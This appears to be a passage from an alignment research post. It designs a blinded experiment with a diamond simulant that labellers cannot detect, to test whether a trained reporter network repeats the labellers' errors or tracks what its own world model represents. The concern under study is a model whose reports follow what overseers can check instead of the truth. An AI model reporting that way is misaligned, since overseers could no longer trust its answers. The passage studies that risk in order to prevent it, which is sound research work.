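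### A simulant that no labeller can detect

A closer test would hide a simulant from both the labellers and the developers until afterwards. One team would make or choose the simulant and keep a sealed list of where it appeared. A second team would collect the labels, train a reporter and record its answers before seeing the list. The labellers would examine the stones with a thermal probe but no magnifier, so they would honestly call every simulant "diamond".

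The network would first learn, without labels, to predict measurements that the labellers never see, such as density, magnified images and the way each stone absorbs light. Otherwise it might be unable to represent the difference between the real gem and the simulant. Its training data should also contain nothing about the simulant. The easiest way to ensure this would be to simulate a world with invented minerals, and teach people an invented word by showing them samples.

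Three versions of the training set, each the size of the stone record, would separate the possible causes of failure.

| Version | Simulants in training | Wrong labels |
|---|---:|---|
| Patterned errors | 20 | All 20 simulants called "diamond" |
| Random errors | 0 | 20 other stones, chosen at random, called "diamond" |
| No errors | 0 | None |

At least 99.5 percent of the labels would be correct in every version. (A real experiment would need many more stones in the same proportions.) The second team would then ask each reporter about new simulants. Before the reveal, both teams should hide a rare variety of real diamond in the test. Otherwise, a reporter that rejected everything unfamiliar would look successful.

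After the reveal, the teams would use correct labels to check whether a linear probe could separate the simulant from diamond inside each network. If it couldn't, the failure might lie in the network's model of the stones rather than in the reporter. The teams would also show the labellers the magnified images and ask whether they took back the word "diamond". This would let the labellers, rather than the team that made the simulant, decide whether it counted as a fake.

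If a reporter rejected the simulants even after training on patterned errors, the network's categories would have affected it more than the labels did, much as Wentworth might expect. If it accepted them only after that training, better labels would be worth paying for. If it accepted them in all three versions, correcting the labels wouldn't help, because the reporter would have learned the wider category even from labels with no mistakes. Repeating the experiment with larger networks would show which result becomes more common as world models grow more detailed.
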